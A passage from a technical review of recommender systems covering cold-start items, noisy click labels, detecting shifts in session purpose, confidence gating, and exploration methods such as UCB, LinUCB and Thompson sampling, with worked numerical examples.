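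The temporal test by Peng and colleagues, in which TIGER almost never found new items, helps explain why. On Amazon sports products, 40.5% of new items had codes made entirely of familiar tokens, but TIGER's Recall@20 for them was only 0.00006. Recall@20 reached 0.01 for new items whose first three tokens matched the start of an established item's code, but only 0.2% of new items had such a match. Each token describes what the previous ones left over, so training on the individual tokens doesn't teach the model how to combine them.

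Peng and colleagues also gave TIGER the correct first two tokens of an item's code and had it generate the rest. On a dataset of interactions between users of the social network Weibo, this raised its accuracy on known items from 12.3% to 75.1%. On new items, accuracy rose from almost zero to only 1.5%. So even when the model starts in the right part of the catalogue, it usually can't finish a new item's code.

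They suggest three remedies. The first computes the tokens more independently of one another, the second scores candidate items directly instead of generating codes, and the third gives the model more context, such as the text of past interactions. The table shows how often the top 20 recommendations included at least one correct item:

| Version of TIGER | Sports, known items | Sports, new items | Weibo, known items | Weibo, new items |
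|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.41% | 0.02% | 75.9% | 0.31% |
| More independent tokens | 1.58% | 0.11% | 77.9% | 0.75% |
| Direct scoring | 4.12% | 1.39% | 32.6% | 0.75% |
| Added context | 3.89% | 0.08% | 81.3% | 1.13% |

Direct scoring helped most with new sports products, and it can rank an item even if its code contains an unfamiliar token. But on the Weibo data, it was less than half as successful as TIGER with established items. A company could avoid that loss by keeping the generative model for established items and scoring new ones separately. *Keeping the Index Open* shows that one system can serve both groups by combining a content-based model with one for established items. The combined system kept the content model's Recall@20 of 0.172 on new items and reached 0.250 on established ones.

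Guan and colleagues keep the generative approach but give each little-known item several codes, any of which leads to it. On three Amazon datasets, their method scored roughly 4 to 12 times as high as the strongest alternative on measures for such items. But their definition of little-known items includes those with up to five interactions in the training data, so the results don't show how well the method works for items with none.

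### Filtering out misleading first clicks

Once a new item starts getting clicks, a few misleading ones can have a large effect. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation*, studied this at Kuaishou, where a video counts as new for its first 24 hours if it has fewer than 50,000 views. New videos were 37.7% more common in the top tenth of clickbait scores than in the bottom tenth, and 28.3% more common in the last three positions of a session than in the first three. New videos therefore get some clicks because of misleading covers and miss others because people never notice them.

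Common filters discard or reduce the weight of training examples that the model predicts badly. This doesn't work for new videos, because the model predicts them badly even when the clicks are genuine. Chen and colleagues instead look up established videos with similar content and calculate how much the user should like each one. The average, weighted by similarity, gives an expected response to the new video. Training then uses a mixture of the expected response and the recorded one:

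corrected label = w × expected response + (1 − w) × recorded response

w = t / (t + 1), where t = r × γ

Here r measures how unlikely the recorded response was under the model's prediction, and γ falls from 1 towards 0 as the video collects interactions. Suppose someone clicks a brand-new video that the model gave a 50% chance of being clicked, so r is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the response estimated from similar videos is only 0.2, w is 0.41 and the corrected label is 0.67 instead of 1. Once γ has fallen to 0.1, the same click gives a label of 0.95. The method keeps t below 1, so the recorded response always has more than half the weight.

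Kuaishou tested this in the retrieval stage of its recommender from 12 to 16 January 2025. For new videos, watch time rose by 2.921%, long views by 2.688% and comments by 2.435%, while short views fell by 2.030%. If the app had just shown new videos more often, short views should have risen too, so the videos were probably reaching more suitable viewers. The test lasted only five days and didn't include a survey of viewer satisfaction.

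The correction also depends on the established videos. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected response approaches the true one if there are enough similar established videos and the model's predictions for them are unbiased. But position and clickbait affect clicks on established videos too. If a misleading cover resembles many earlier ones that also attracted clicks, the expected response will be high and the false click will remain. The method also underrates an unusually good video that resembles ordinary ones, because it bases the expected response on how people responded to those.

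## Handling sessions whose purpose changes

An online shop may have years of clicks showing which running shoes a customer likes, but those clicks are little help when the customer needs a present for a six-year-old. Even if one part of the recommender detects the change, another can undo the correction. *GenCI* (2026) gives the example of a reader who turns from history books to photography. The retrieval stage finds photography books, but the ranker still puts history books above them because they match the reader's long-term record.

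### Signs that a session is volatile

A click log doesn't record what people came for, so a system has to look for signs of volatility in its predictions and in the clicks. One sign is high entropy in the next-item prediction, calculated with the same formula used to choose questions for new users. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) converts entropy into an effective number of candidates, which is 2 to the power H when H is in bits. If a model gives one category a 70% chance and three others 10% each, H is 1.36 bits and the effective number is 2.6. If all four are equally likely, the effective number is 4. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) lists two simpler measures, the highest probability and the gap between the leading candidates.

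Entropy can be high even when the session's purpose is clear. If a model gives ten nearly identical pairs of running socks a 10% chance each, entropy is 3.3 bits, even though all the probability is on one kind of product. *Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Decoding for LLM-Based Sequential Recommendation* (2025) therefore adds up the probabilities within each cluster of similar items before calculating entropy, which gives 0 bits here.

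Entropy can also be low just after a change, because the model still gives shoes a high probability. Comparing two models can expose this mistake. *Compositions of Variant Experts for Integrating Short-Term and Long-Term Preferences* (2025) distinguishes short-term models, which use only the current session, from long-term models, which also use earlier ones. If the short-term model gives toys a 90% chance and shoes 10%, while the long-term model gives the reverse, each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits even though the models favor different products.

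The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2, where M is the average of P and Q

In bits, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For the two models, M gives each category 50%, so H(M) is 1 and the divergence is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

### From running shoes to a child's gift

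The same formula can compare the categories that a shopper clicked earlier with those they clicked recently. Suppose a session has 15 clicks so far:

| | Running shoes | Sportswear | Toys | Children's books | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten clicks | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Last five clicks | 20% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Average of the two | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 1.69 |

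The divergence is 1.69 − (0.72 + 1.37) / 2, or about 0.64. If the same 15 clicks had come in random order, a divergence this high would occur 0.5% of the time.

Shorter sessions give much less reliable scores. A shopper may be equally interested in two categories throughout a visit and pick between them at random with each click. If the system compares the first two clicks with the next two, it will get the maximum score of 1 in one out of eight such sessions, even though the shopper's interests haven't changed.

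Ordinary browsing isn't in random order either. *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) analysed the histories of 4,997 users of the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Neighbouring items had an average similarity of 0.630, compared with 0.238 after shuffling. Similarity within a window fell to 0.444 as the window grew to 20 items. People tend to look at several similar things and then move on, so a comparison with random order will flag many normal visits. A team should also check how high the score usually is in its own shop.

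Even a reliable score of 0.64 doesn't show why the clicks changed. The shopper may have bought the shoes, put them off until later, or handed the phone to someone else. The score would be the same if the shopper had moved from toys to shoes instead. It also depends on how the shop defines its categories. Someone preparing for a race might go from shoes to water bottles to energy gels, which would score high although the purpose stayed the same. Someone who chooses their own shoes and then looks for a pair for their niece might score 0 if the shop has a single category for running shoes.

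### Missing data and missing context

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, separates two reasons why a system may be unable to predict a response:

response = f(x) + g(x, t) + noise

Here x is the user and item, f is stable taste, and g is the effect of circumstances at time t. Missing data means the system has too few observations to estimate f, as with new users and new items. Missing context means g depends on something the system can't observe, such as whom the shopper is buying for. More clicks on shoes would help the system estimate f but wouldn't supply the missing context. A system that bases its confidence on the length of a history can therefore be overconfident about a customer with 2,000 past clicks.

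### When a confidence gate helps

A confidence gate uses the model's prediction only when a confidence score c reaches a threshold t. Otherwise, the system falls back on a safe default, such as a popularity ranking. Doku defines selective accuracy as the accuracy of the predictions that pass the gate:

SA(t) = P(correct | c ≥ t)

Raising the threshold should make the remaining predictions more accurate. Doku proves that it never makes them less accurate if and only if there are no inversions. There are no inversions when, for any two thresholds a < b, predictions with confidence from a up to b are no more accurate on average than those with confidence of at least b.

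The proof takes one line of algebra. Of the predictions that pass threshold a, let w be the share that also pass b. Then

SA(a) = w · SA(b) + (1 − w) · (accuracy between a and b)

This weighted average is above SA(b) if and only if the predictions between a and b are more accurate than the rest. Moving the threshold from a to b lowers accuracy in that case and does no harm otherwise.

Suppose a model is correct on 30% of its 200 low-confidence predictions, 60% of its 300 medium-confidence predictions and 50% of its 500 high-confidence predictions. Dropping the low-confidence group raises accuracy from 49% to 53.8%, but dropping the medium-confidence group as well lowers it to 50%. A team can find cases where accuracy falls as confidence rises by grouping past predictions by confidence and checking the accuracy of each group.

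The theorem covers only the predictions that pass the gate, but users in the rejected sessions still see recommendations. The gate therefore improves overall accuracy only if the fallback is more accurate than the model on those sessions. Suppose a model is right for 12% of the 800 sessions it is confident about and 6% of the other 200, while a popularity ranking would be right for 4% of those 200. With the gate, selective accuracy rises from 10.8% to 12%, but accuracy over all sessions falls from 10.8% to 10.4%.

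### Testing the gate on film ratings

Doku tested several confidence signals on MovieLens 100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings, by training a model on earlier ratings and predicting later ones. The test removed the least confident predictions in five steps, up to 25% of the total, and recalculated the model's typical error in stars after each step. With a good signal the error should keep falling, so each rise counted as a violation:

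| Confidence signal | Error with all predictions | After removing 10% | After removing 25% | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 | 3 |
| Number of past ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 | 3 |
| How recent and frequent the ratings are | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 | 2 |
| Agreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 | 1 |

The gate based on the number of ratings helped at first, probably because it removed cases with very little data. After that it did worse than random removal. When Doku tested the model on new users, where missing data was the main problem, using a count of each film's ratings reduced the error at every step, from 1.057 to 1.012.

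Combining counts with the recency signal produced three or four violations, more than recency alone. Adjusting the thresholds to recent data also increased violations, to 14 over four successive blocks of ratings, compared with 11 for fixed thresholds. Moving the threshold can't add the information missing from a score that measures the wrong kind of uncertainty.

This is a small study by one author, and the evidence about changing tastes comes from one dataset. A useless signal would produce two or three violations in five steps by chance, so the difference between three and one means little. The errors after removing 25% are better evidence, although Doku gives no confidence intervals for them. The test also concerns differences between earlier and later ratings, which may not resemble a change of purpose during one visit. Agreement among models doesn't measure context directly, so its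 good result doesn't show that the system identified what changed.

### Asking a language model what a session is for

Some systems try to infer the purpose itself. *IntentRec* (Oh, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) describes a Netflix model that uses recent and long-term behaviour to predict what a person wants from a visit, such as a film or a game, and recommends items based on this prediction. A language model can describe purposes in more detail, but running one for every session is expensive.

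Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *SPRINT*, send only the most uncertain tenth of training sessions to a language model. They first rank the sessions by two scores. The first is an entropy score over the items in the session, which they treat as a sign of mixed interests. The other is −log p, where p is the probability that an ordinary recommender gave to the session's last item. If r₁ and r₂ are a session's places in the two rankings, its combined score is

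1 / (60 + r₁) + 1 / (60 + r₂)

A session ranked 40th on both lists scores 0.0200, while one ranked first on one list and 1,000th on the other scores 0.0173, so the formula favours sessions that look uncertain in both ways.

For each selected session, the language model picks likely purposes from a shared list, such as "fragrance-free products", and adds a new one only if nothing fits. It then tries to identify the session's last item among six candidates using those purposes. If it picks the wrong item, it revises the purposes and tries again, up to three times. A small network learns from the accepted answers and predicts purposes for all other sessions, so the app doesn't need the language model when it makes recommendations.

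Choosing the uncertain sessions gave better recommendations than choosing sessions at random on all three datasets, which covered beauty products, books and local businesses. On beauty products, the correct item was among the top 20 in 4.56% of sessions with the ordinary recommender and 7.40% with the full system. Adding the language model's purposes without the check raised the share to 5.85%, and the check raised it to 6.19%. The rest of the gain came from spreading the purposes to similar sessions.

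The check is fairly weak. A program that guessed at random among the six items, without repeating a wrong answer, would pass half the time within three attempts. Passing also shows only that a description helps predict a click, not that it states the shopper's actual purpose. One of the two scores requires the session's last item, so it can select past sessions for training but can't detect a change while someone is still browsing. A live system could instead calculate −log p for the latest click.

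Deciding when to move on from the current products is harder for language models. *SESSIONINTENTBENCH* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models part of a shopping session and asked whether to keep showing similar products or try something different. Without extra training, the text-only and image-reading models averaged 42.34%. GPT-4o reached 58.42% with step-by-step reasoning, and the best fine-tuned model reached 59.93%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 63.15%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The correct answers came from paid annotators, who could only guess what the shoppers wanted.

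A recommender can appear to rank the wrong item because its output was misread, even if it interpreted the session correctly. Tiwari, Rekha and Mundotiya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Analysis of PO4ISR*, found that a program reading one system's answers had mistaken numbers in product names for ranking positions, such as reading "Pack of 48" as 48th place. Asking for item numbers instead of names raised the share of correct first choices on video games from 26% to 35%, with no change to the reasoning instructions.

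### Recovering after a shift

*Continual Graph Memory for Adaptive Recommendation under Intent Drift* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a system recovers when purposes change. The paper's system, CGM-Rec, keeps notes on recent successes and failures and a graph of how products relate to one another. It updates both as it learns what people chose, without retraining its language model.

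The test used 78 shopping sessions about food, then 77 about electronics and 83 about clothing. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the 20 sessions before and after each change was 1.000 for the move to electronics and 0.979 for the move to clothing. For each session, the system ranked 20 candidates. The table shows how often the correct one was in the top five, which would happen 25% of the time by chance:

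| Change | System | Before the change | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food to electronics | CGM-Rec | 60% | 55% |
| Food to electronics | Same system without graph updates | 57% | 49% |
| Electronics to clothing | CGM-Rec | 55% | 51% |
| Electronics to clothing | Same system without graph updates | 49% | 44% |

Accuracy fell immediately after both changes. The version without graph updates dropped to 48% after the first change and 43% after the second, and later regained only one percentage point each time (11.1% and 16.7% of what it had lost). Nguyen and colleagues report that CGM-Rec recovered a larger share of its losses, but it was still five points below its earlier level after the first change and four points below after the second.

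Each figure comes from a window of 20 sessions, averaged over five runs, so five percentage points correspond to one session. Some categories may also be harder to predict than others. If clothing is harder than electronics, accuracy would fall after a switch to clothing even if the system adapted perfectly. Running the categories in a different order would help separate differences in difficulty from poor adaptation.

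The data also don't track users across sessions, so the test shows how a system responds when the mix of requests changes, not when one person changes their mind. Speed is another obstacle to using CGM-Rec in a live feed, since it took an average of 9.6 seconds per recommendation, including the memory update.

### A procedure for live sessions

No study cited here tests a complete procedure on real users, but the evidence supports trying these steps in order, starting with the least disruptive:

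1. **Detect.** Track the divergence between earlier and recent categories, and the disagreement between short-term and long-term models. Give less weight to clicks that look accidental, judging viewing time by the product. In an example from Guo, Bisht and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, ten seconds is a typical time to look at a phone case but very short for a laptop, which people usually view for 200 seconds.
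2. **Shift weight towards recent history.** Suppose the short-term model gives toys a 60% chance and the long-term model gives them 2%. If the short-term model has 30% of the weight, the combined estimate is 19%. Raising its weight to 70% brings the estimate to 43%. Apply the change to retrieval as well as ranking, so that one stage doesn't undo the other.
3. **Widen the range of items.** While both purposes remain plausible, show some products for each. The next click will then help to tell them apart. Any further bonus for uncertain items is a separate decision about exploration.
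4. **Ask.** If the page still can't serve both purposes well, ask one short question, such as whether the shopper is looking for a gift. Entropy can guide the choice of question, as it does for new users. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) measures it by having a language model recommend items several times from the same conversation. If the user has already written down what they want today, use that instead of asking.
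5. **Fall back to a simple ranking.** If the purpose is still unclear, show popular items, preferably from the categories in the current session. Do this only if past data show that the simple ranking beats the model in similar sessions.

### The cost of a false alarm

Most sessions don't change purpose, so even a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions change, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. It will flag 40 sessions that changed and 95 that didn't, so about 30% of its alarms are correct.

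Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, G the gain from switching to recent history when the purpose has changed, and L the loss from switching when it hasn't. Switching is worthwhile on average only if

p · G > (1 − p) · L

With these numbers, G must be at least 2.4 times L. If switching adds 0.2 clicks to a session that changed (G) and removes 0.1 from one that didn't (L), acting on every alarm gains 8 clicks and loses 9.5, a net loss of 1.5.

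Waiting for a second alarm can reverse this result. If errors on successive clicks were independent, the detector would flag 32 sessions that changed and about 10 that didn't, for a net gain of about 5 clicks. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the shopper sees the wrong products while the system waits. False alarms also tend to cluster, since someone who opens one product out of curiosity may look at two or three more. A team should therefore measure how often repeated alarms are wrong in its own sessions.

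A false alarm does more lasting damage if it changes the user's long-term profile. *PaperFlow* (2026), a system that recommends research papers each day, labels a new interest "observing" until it has enough evidence to change the label to "shifting". It also limits how much any topic's weight can change in one round. With a limit of 10 percentage points, a topic that starts at 5% needs three rounds to reach 35%, however many papers the reader opens on the first day.

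With a limit like that, recommendations would change too slowly for someone who needs a present tonight. A shop can avoid the conflict by keeping two estimates of a shopper's interests: one that adapts during the session and expires afterwards, and a long-term profile that changes only when an interest returns on later visits. The shopper can then see toys this evening and running shoes next week.

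## Choosing how to explore

An app can fill one slot with either an established video, whose click rate is 10%, or a new video, whose true click rate is 15%. The app shows the new video 20 times, then always picks whichever video has the higher recorded rate. The new video has a 17.6% chance of getting at most one click in those 20 showings. Its recorded rate would then be at most 5%, and the app would never show it again, so no later evidence could correct the estimate. If the app overrates a video instead, it keeps showing it and collects the evidence needed to correct the estimate.

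Researchers call a rule "greedy" if it always picks the option with the best average result so far. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives a simple example of how such a rule can fail. The rule first tries each of two options once, and the better one happens to fail while the worse one succeeds. The better option's average is now 0, and the worse option's average will always stay above 0 because of its first success, so the rule keeps picking the worse option for ever. Starting with many trials of each option doesn't remove the risk.

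Knowing how the options relate to one another doesn't always help either. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that a greedy rule can get stuck on a "decoy" option. Unlucky early results from the other options lead the rule to a wrong model in which the decoy is best. The decoy then performs as that model predicts, so its results never correct the error.

### When a model retrains on its own choices

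Retraining can repeat this mistake across a whole catalogue. A model that underrates new items shows few of them, so its next training set contains few examples of how people respond to them. Gudmundsson and colleagues report from Pinterest that when the underrating is severe, giving those few examples more weight in training is not enough to correct it.

The loop can also make users more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 people with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and each person chose one item they hadn't chosen before. People knew almost exactly how much they would like each item, but favoured items near the top of the list. The tenth item had to be 6.3 times as attractive as the first to be chosen over it.

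In the simulation, people's choices became slightly more alike after a single round of training, but this effect then faded. When the recommenders retrained at every step, all four realistic ones made people's choices more alike than perfect recommendations would have, without giving people any extra value. The people who got the least value were generally those whose choices had converged most.

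The strength of the effect depends on the recommender and the data. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of monthly retraining with eight recommenders, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a person picks from the recommended list instead of choosing unaided. With three of the recommenders, raising this rate from 0 to 1 on the Amazon data more than doubled the average overlap between two customers' purchases. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most 15%, and with one recommender it fell slightly.

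The evidence about individual variety is weaker. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that the feedback loop makes each person's purchases more varied. Their later work attributes that result to comparing different adoption rates at the end of the simulation. Within any one run, variety fell month after month. This happened at every adoption rate tested, including zero, so recommendations can't be the only cause. Simulated people who choose without recommendations draw 80% of their options from their own past favourites and popular items, which probably narrows their choices by itself.

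Early luck also matters for the people who make the items. In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) simulated a platform where everyone agrees on which creators are best and follows a recommended creator only if that creator is better than everyone they already follow. They counted an outcome as fair to the third-best creator, for example, if that creator ended up among the three most followed. When the platform recommended creators in proportion to their follower counts, the creator least likely to get a fair outcome got one in 57% of runs.

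Recommending creators at random raised that figure only to 58%. Someone who has already seen a better creator won't follow a weaker one, so the order in which people see creators matters as well as how often. Splitting users into equal groups and first showing each group a different ordered pair of creators raised the minimum to at least 80%. However, 1,000 creators would require 999,000 groups, and the method helps less on platforms where some creators already have an unfair lead.

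### Four ways to explore

The simplest remedy for a greedy rule is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). The app shows the item it estimates to be best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an item at random. This guarantees that every item gets more trials, but it wastes many of them. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, a second in 400 of 1,000, and a third in 2 of 5. The second is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third might be better, but ε-greedy still tries the second and third equally often.

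An upper confidence bound (UCB) directs trials towards uncertain items. The app scores each item by its average plus a bonus for uncertainty, and shows the item with the highest score. In a standard version called UCB1, the score is

clicks / n + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the app has shown the item and t is the total number of visits. Take an established video with a 10% click rate after 10,000 showings, and a new one with 1 click in 20. The first scores about 0.14 and the second about 1.01. If the new video's rate stays at 5%, the app will show it more than 2,000 times before its score falls below the other's. The formula allows for click rates anywhere between 0 and 100%, so an app where rates are always low should use a smaller bonus.

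LinUCB makes the uncertainty depend on who is visiting. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) introduced it in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. Write x for a list of numbers that describes the user and the item, and r for the response, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. For each item, the app keeps two running totals over its past showings:

A = I + Σ x xᵀ and b = Σ r x

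Here I is the identity matrix. The app then shows the item with the highest score:

xᵀA⁻¹b + α √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first term predicts the click rate, assuming this rate is a weighted sum of the features. The second term is the bonus, and α sets its size. Suppose x records only whether someone is a football fan, as (1, 0) for fans and (0, 1) for everyone else. After the app shows a video to 99 fans and nobody else, the bonus is 0.1α for the next fan but still α for other people.

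Li and colleagues tested the method on more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. The method got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored user features, and its advantage was larger when data were scarcer.

Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a bonus. For each item, the app keeps a probability distribution over possible click rates. On every visit, it draws one rate from each distribution and shows the item with the highest draw. For clicks, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a / (a + b). Each click adds 1 to a, and each showing without a click adds 1 to b. The starting values of a and b form the prior, which is what the app assumes before it has any data.

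An item's chance of winning the draw equals the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best. In the example from Russo and colleagues, the first option wins 82% of draws, the third wins 18%, and the second almost none.

### What each method risks and records

| Method | What it needs | Which items it tries | Propensities in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | Any model that predicts clicks | All of them equally | Known exactly |
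| UCB | Counts of clicks and showings | Those with few showings | 1 for the item shown, 0 for the rest |
| LinUCB | Features that predict clicks in a roughly linear way | Those untested on similar users | 1 for the item shown, 0 for the rest |
| Thompson sampling | A prior for each item | Those with a real chance of being best | Calculable from the distributions |

The methods also differ in who bears the risk of a poor recommendation. With ε-greedy, every visit has the same chance of a random recommendation. With UCB, everyone who arrives while an item's bonus is high sees that item, so all the risk of trying it falls on its first audience. Thompson sampling shows some visitors the new item and others the favourite, in proportions that change as evidence comes in.

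To evaluate other policies later, a team needs to know each item's propensity, which is the probability that the system would show it. Propensities are easy to calculate for ε-greedy. With K items, the favourite has a propensity of 1 − ε + ε/K and every other item has ε/K. If ε is 10% and there are 100 items, these are 90.1% and 0.1%, so a click on any item but the favourite can get a weight of 1,000 in an estimate that weights clicks by inverse propensity. UCB and LinUCB make no random choices, but a team using them can keep the logs usable for evaluation by choosing items at random on a small share of visits.

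Thompson sampling makes random choices but doesn't calculate their probabilities. Jeunen (2025), in *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling*, derives them from the distributions. For the first of K items,

propensity = ∫ f₁(r) · F₂(r) · … · F_K(r) dr

where f₁ is the probability density of the first item's draw and F₂(r), for example, is the probability that the second item's draw is below r. The paper gives exact formulas for Beta distributions and reduces the normal case to a function that standard software can compute. The alternative is to repeat the draws many times for every recommendation, which Jeunen considers too expensive for most uses. The app should save each propensity when it makes the choice, because the distributions change with every update. An item that almost never wins the draw will still have a propensity close to zero, so the log may contain too little evidence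 about it.

### Setting a new item's chance of a trial

Thompson sampling depends heavily on the prior while an item has no data. Suppose a new item competes with an established one whose click rate is known to be 10%. A draw from a Beta(1, b) distribution exceeds 10% with probability 0.9 to the power b. The table also shows what happens if the app handles 10,000 visits before it next updates its estimates, and the new item's true click rate is only 1%:

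| Prior | Average of the prior | Share of draws won | Showings before the update | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 90% | 9,000 | 810 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 39% | 3,900 | 350 |
| Beta(1, 28) | 3.4% | 5% | 520 | 47 |

With a Beta(1, 9) distribution, the new item wins fewer than half the draws even though its average matches the established item's rate, because most draws are below the average and a few are far above it.

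Beta(1, 1) is a common default prior because it makes every click rate equally likely. It would do little harm if the app updated after every showing, since 27 showings without a click would turn it into Beta(1, 28). But large services often update only every few hours, and until the first update the prior alone determines how often a new item appears.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, reverse the calculation. The engineer chooses the new item's chance of beating the current best item, and the method finds a prior that produces it. Against a known click rate of 10%, a 5% chance requires b = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9, or about 28.4. The full method also allows for uncertainty about the best item's rate. It treats both draws as roughly normal and solves

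(m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁ + v₂) = z

for m₁, the average of the new item's prior. The best item's average is m₂, v₁ and v₂ are the two variances, and z is −1.645 for a 5% chance.

The engineer must also choose how many showings the prior counts for. A prior that counts for more showings protects against early noise but holds back a good item for longer. Suppose the best item has a 10% click rate after 10,000 showings. To give a new item a 5% chance of being shown at the start, a prior that counts for 100 showings needs an average click rate of about 6%, and one that counts for 1,000 needs about 8.3%. If the new item then gets 15 clicks in 100 showings, its estimated click rate rises to 10.5% with the first prior but only to 8.9% with the second.

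Zhao and colleagues first checked that the method produces the target chance. Across their test settings, the average error was below one percentage point. That is accurate enough for a target of 10%, but an error of that size could nearly double the actual chance when the target is 1%.

They then simulated ten rounds of 10,000 visits, with five items whose click rates ran from 5% to 9%. In the fifth round they added an item with a click rate of 1%. The best dynamic prior earned 8,798 clicks and Beta(1, 1) earned 8,034. Nearly all of this gap could come from a single round, because a new item with a Beta(1, 1) prior would win 91% of draws against a 9% favourite and lose about 730 clicks before the first update. Fixing the new item at 3% of showings for one round earned 8,762 clicks, about as many as the dynamic prior. Since the new item was always a bad one, methods that showed it less had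 an advantage, and the simulation doesn't test how quickly a method finds a good item.

The live test ran for 20 days on the gaming platform Roblox, which uses Thompson sampling to choose thumbnails for games. Zhao and colleagues assigned games at random to the existing system or to a dynamic prior with a 3% or 10% starting chance:

| | Existing system | 3% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
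| Change in showings that led to a long enough play session | – | +0.20% | +0.19% |
| Showings spent on thumbnails that didn't win | 64.1% | 52.1% | 50.6% |

The existing system was a weak comparison because, whenever a developer added a thumbnail, it deleted the results for the game's other thumbnails and restarted each at Beta(1, 1). The improvement may therefore come from keeping old results as much as from the new prior. New thumbnails eventually won about 72% of the time with either setting, so a starting chance of 3% or 10% was far too low. They recovered from it because the system kept learning. Roblox launched the 10% version, partly because developers could barely see a 3% share on their traffic charts and thought the system was neglecting their new thumbnails.

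### Pinterest's uncertainty bonuses

Thompson sampling and UCB1 both keep statistics for each item, whereas Pinterest's ranking model predicts engagement from features shared across billions of Pins. Estimating the uncertainty of such a model is difficult. Gudmundsson and colleagues began with a bonus that depends only on how often people have seen a Pin:

bonus = α / √(1 + β × impressions)

α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how fast it shrinks. If α is 0.02 and β is 0.01, a Pin nobody has seen gets a bonus of 0.02, which falls to 0.01 after 300 impressions and 0.002 after 9,900. A new Pin with a predicted engagement rate of 3% would rank above an often-shown Pin at 4% for roughly its first 300 impressions. This bonus is close to the one in LinUCB with a single constant feature, which is α / √(1 + n).

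The engineers tried adding the bonus inside the ranking model and adding it to the final score. Both worked, but the bonus in the final score was easier to adjust because changing it didn't require retraining.

A count of impressions treats a recipe that 300 cooks have seen as equally well tested for cooks and for motorcyclists. Pinterest's second version, called neural-linear UCB, distinguishes between them. It takes the numbers in the last hidden layer of the ranking network, written φ, as a description of the user, the Pin and the context, and calculates

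bonus = α √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), where H = λI + Σ φφᵀ, summing over recent examples

This is LinUCB's bonus with features the network has learned. The constant λ keeps H invertible. Because H grows with the number of examples, four times as many would halve the bonus. Pinterest therefore multiplies α by the square root of the ratio of the sample size to a fixed reference size, so that the amount of data doesn't change how much the system explores.

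These are the gains in engagement volume on Related Pins:

| Bonus | Compared with | All new Pins | Under-explored Pins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression count | No bonus | +2.95% | +3.12% |
| Neural-linear | Impression count | +5.83% | +5.32% |

Part of each gain may simply come from showing new Pins more often. Pinterest uses the neural-linear bonus in its final ranker and keeps the impression-count bonus in an earlier, lighter model, where simplicity matters more. Better predictions for new Pins also reduce the need for either bonus, since an accurately scored Pin needs less of a boost to be shown.

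### Who pays for exploration

Some users bear more of the burden of exploration than others. With ε-greedy at 1%, someone who watches 500 videos a day sees about five random choices a day, while someone who watches 20 sees about one every five days. LinUCB and neural-linear UCB give the largest bonuses when a user is unlike the people in the data, so people with unusual tastes will tend to see more uncertain items. If they keep using the system, they may also benefit most from what it learns.

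One protection is a minimum relevance score. Pinterest's search requires a new Pin to reach this minimum to get the full benefit of exploration, and it multiplies the Pin's exploration bonus by its relevance score raised to a power. If that power is 2, a Pin with a relevance of 0.9 keeps 81% of its bonus and one with 0.5 keeps 25%. Russo and colleagues describe a general version that allows only options whose expected reward exceeds a set level.

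A floor can bring back the original problem, because an item that the model wrongly scores below it gets no trials. A floor works better when the score doesn't depend on past clicks. Pinterest's relevance model relies mostly on content, so it has less bias against new Pins than the engagement model does. Results from similar items can also raise an excluded item's estimate above the floor.

Delayed feedback can make any of these methods explore an item too much. In the example with 10,000 visits between updates, UCB would show the new item on all 10,000, because its score wouldn't change until the update. Pinterest's simpler bonus reduces this problem by using impressions counted in real time, so the bonus can shrink before any click data arrive.

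An exposure limit is a cruder safeguard that works with every method. If the app shows a new item no more than 500 times between updates, an item with a 1% click rate can lose it at most 45 clicks compared with showing a favourite that has a 10% click rate. Limiting how many uncertain items each person sees would similarly protect heavy users. But a limit also delays good items.

### When there is too little time to learn

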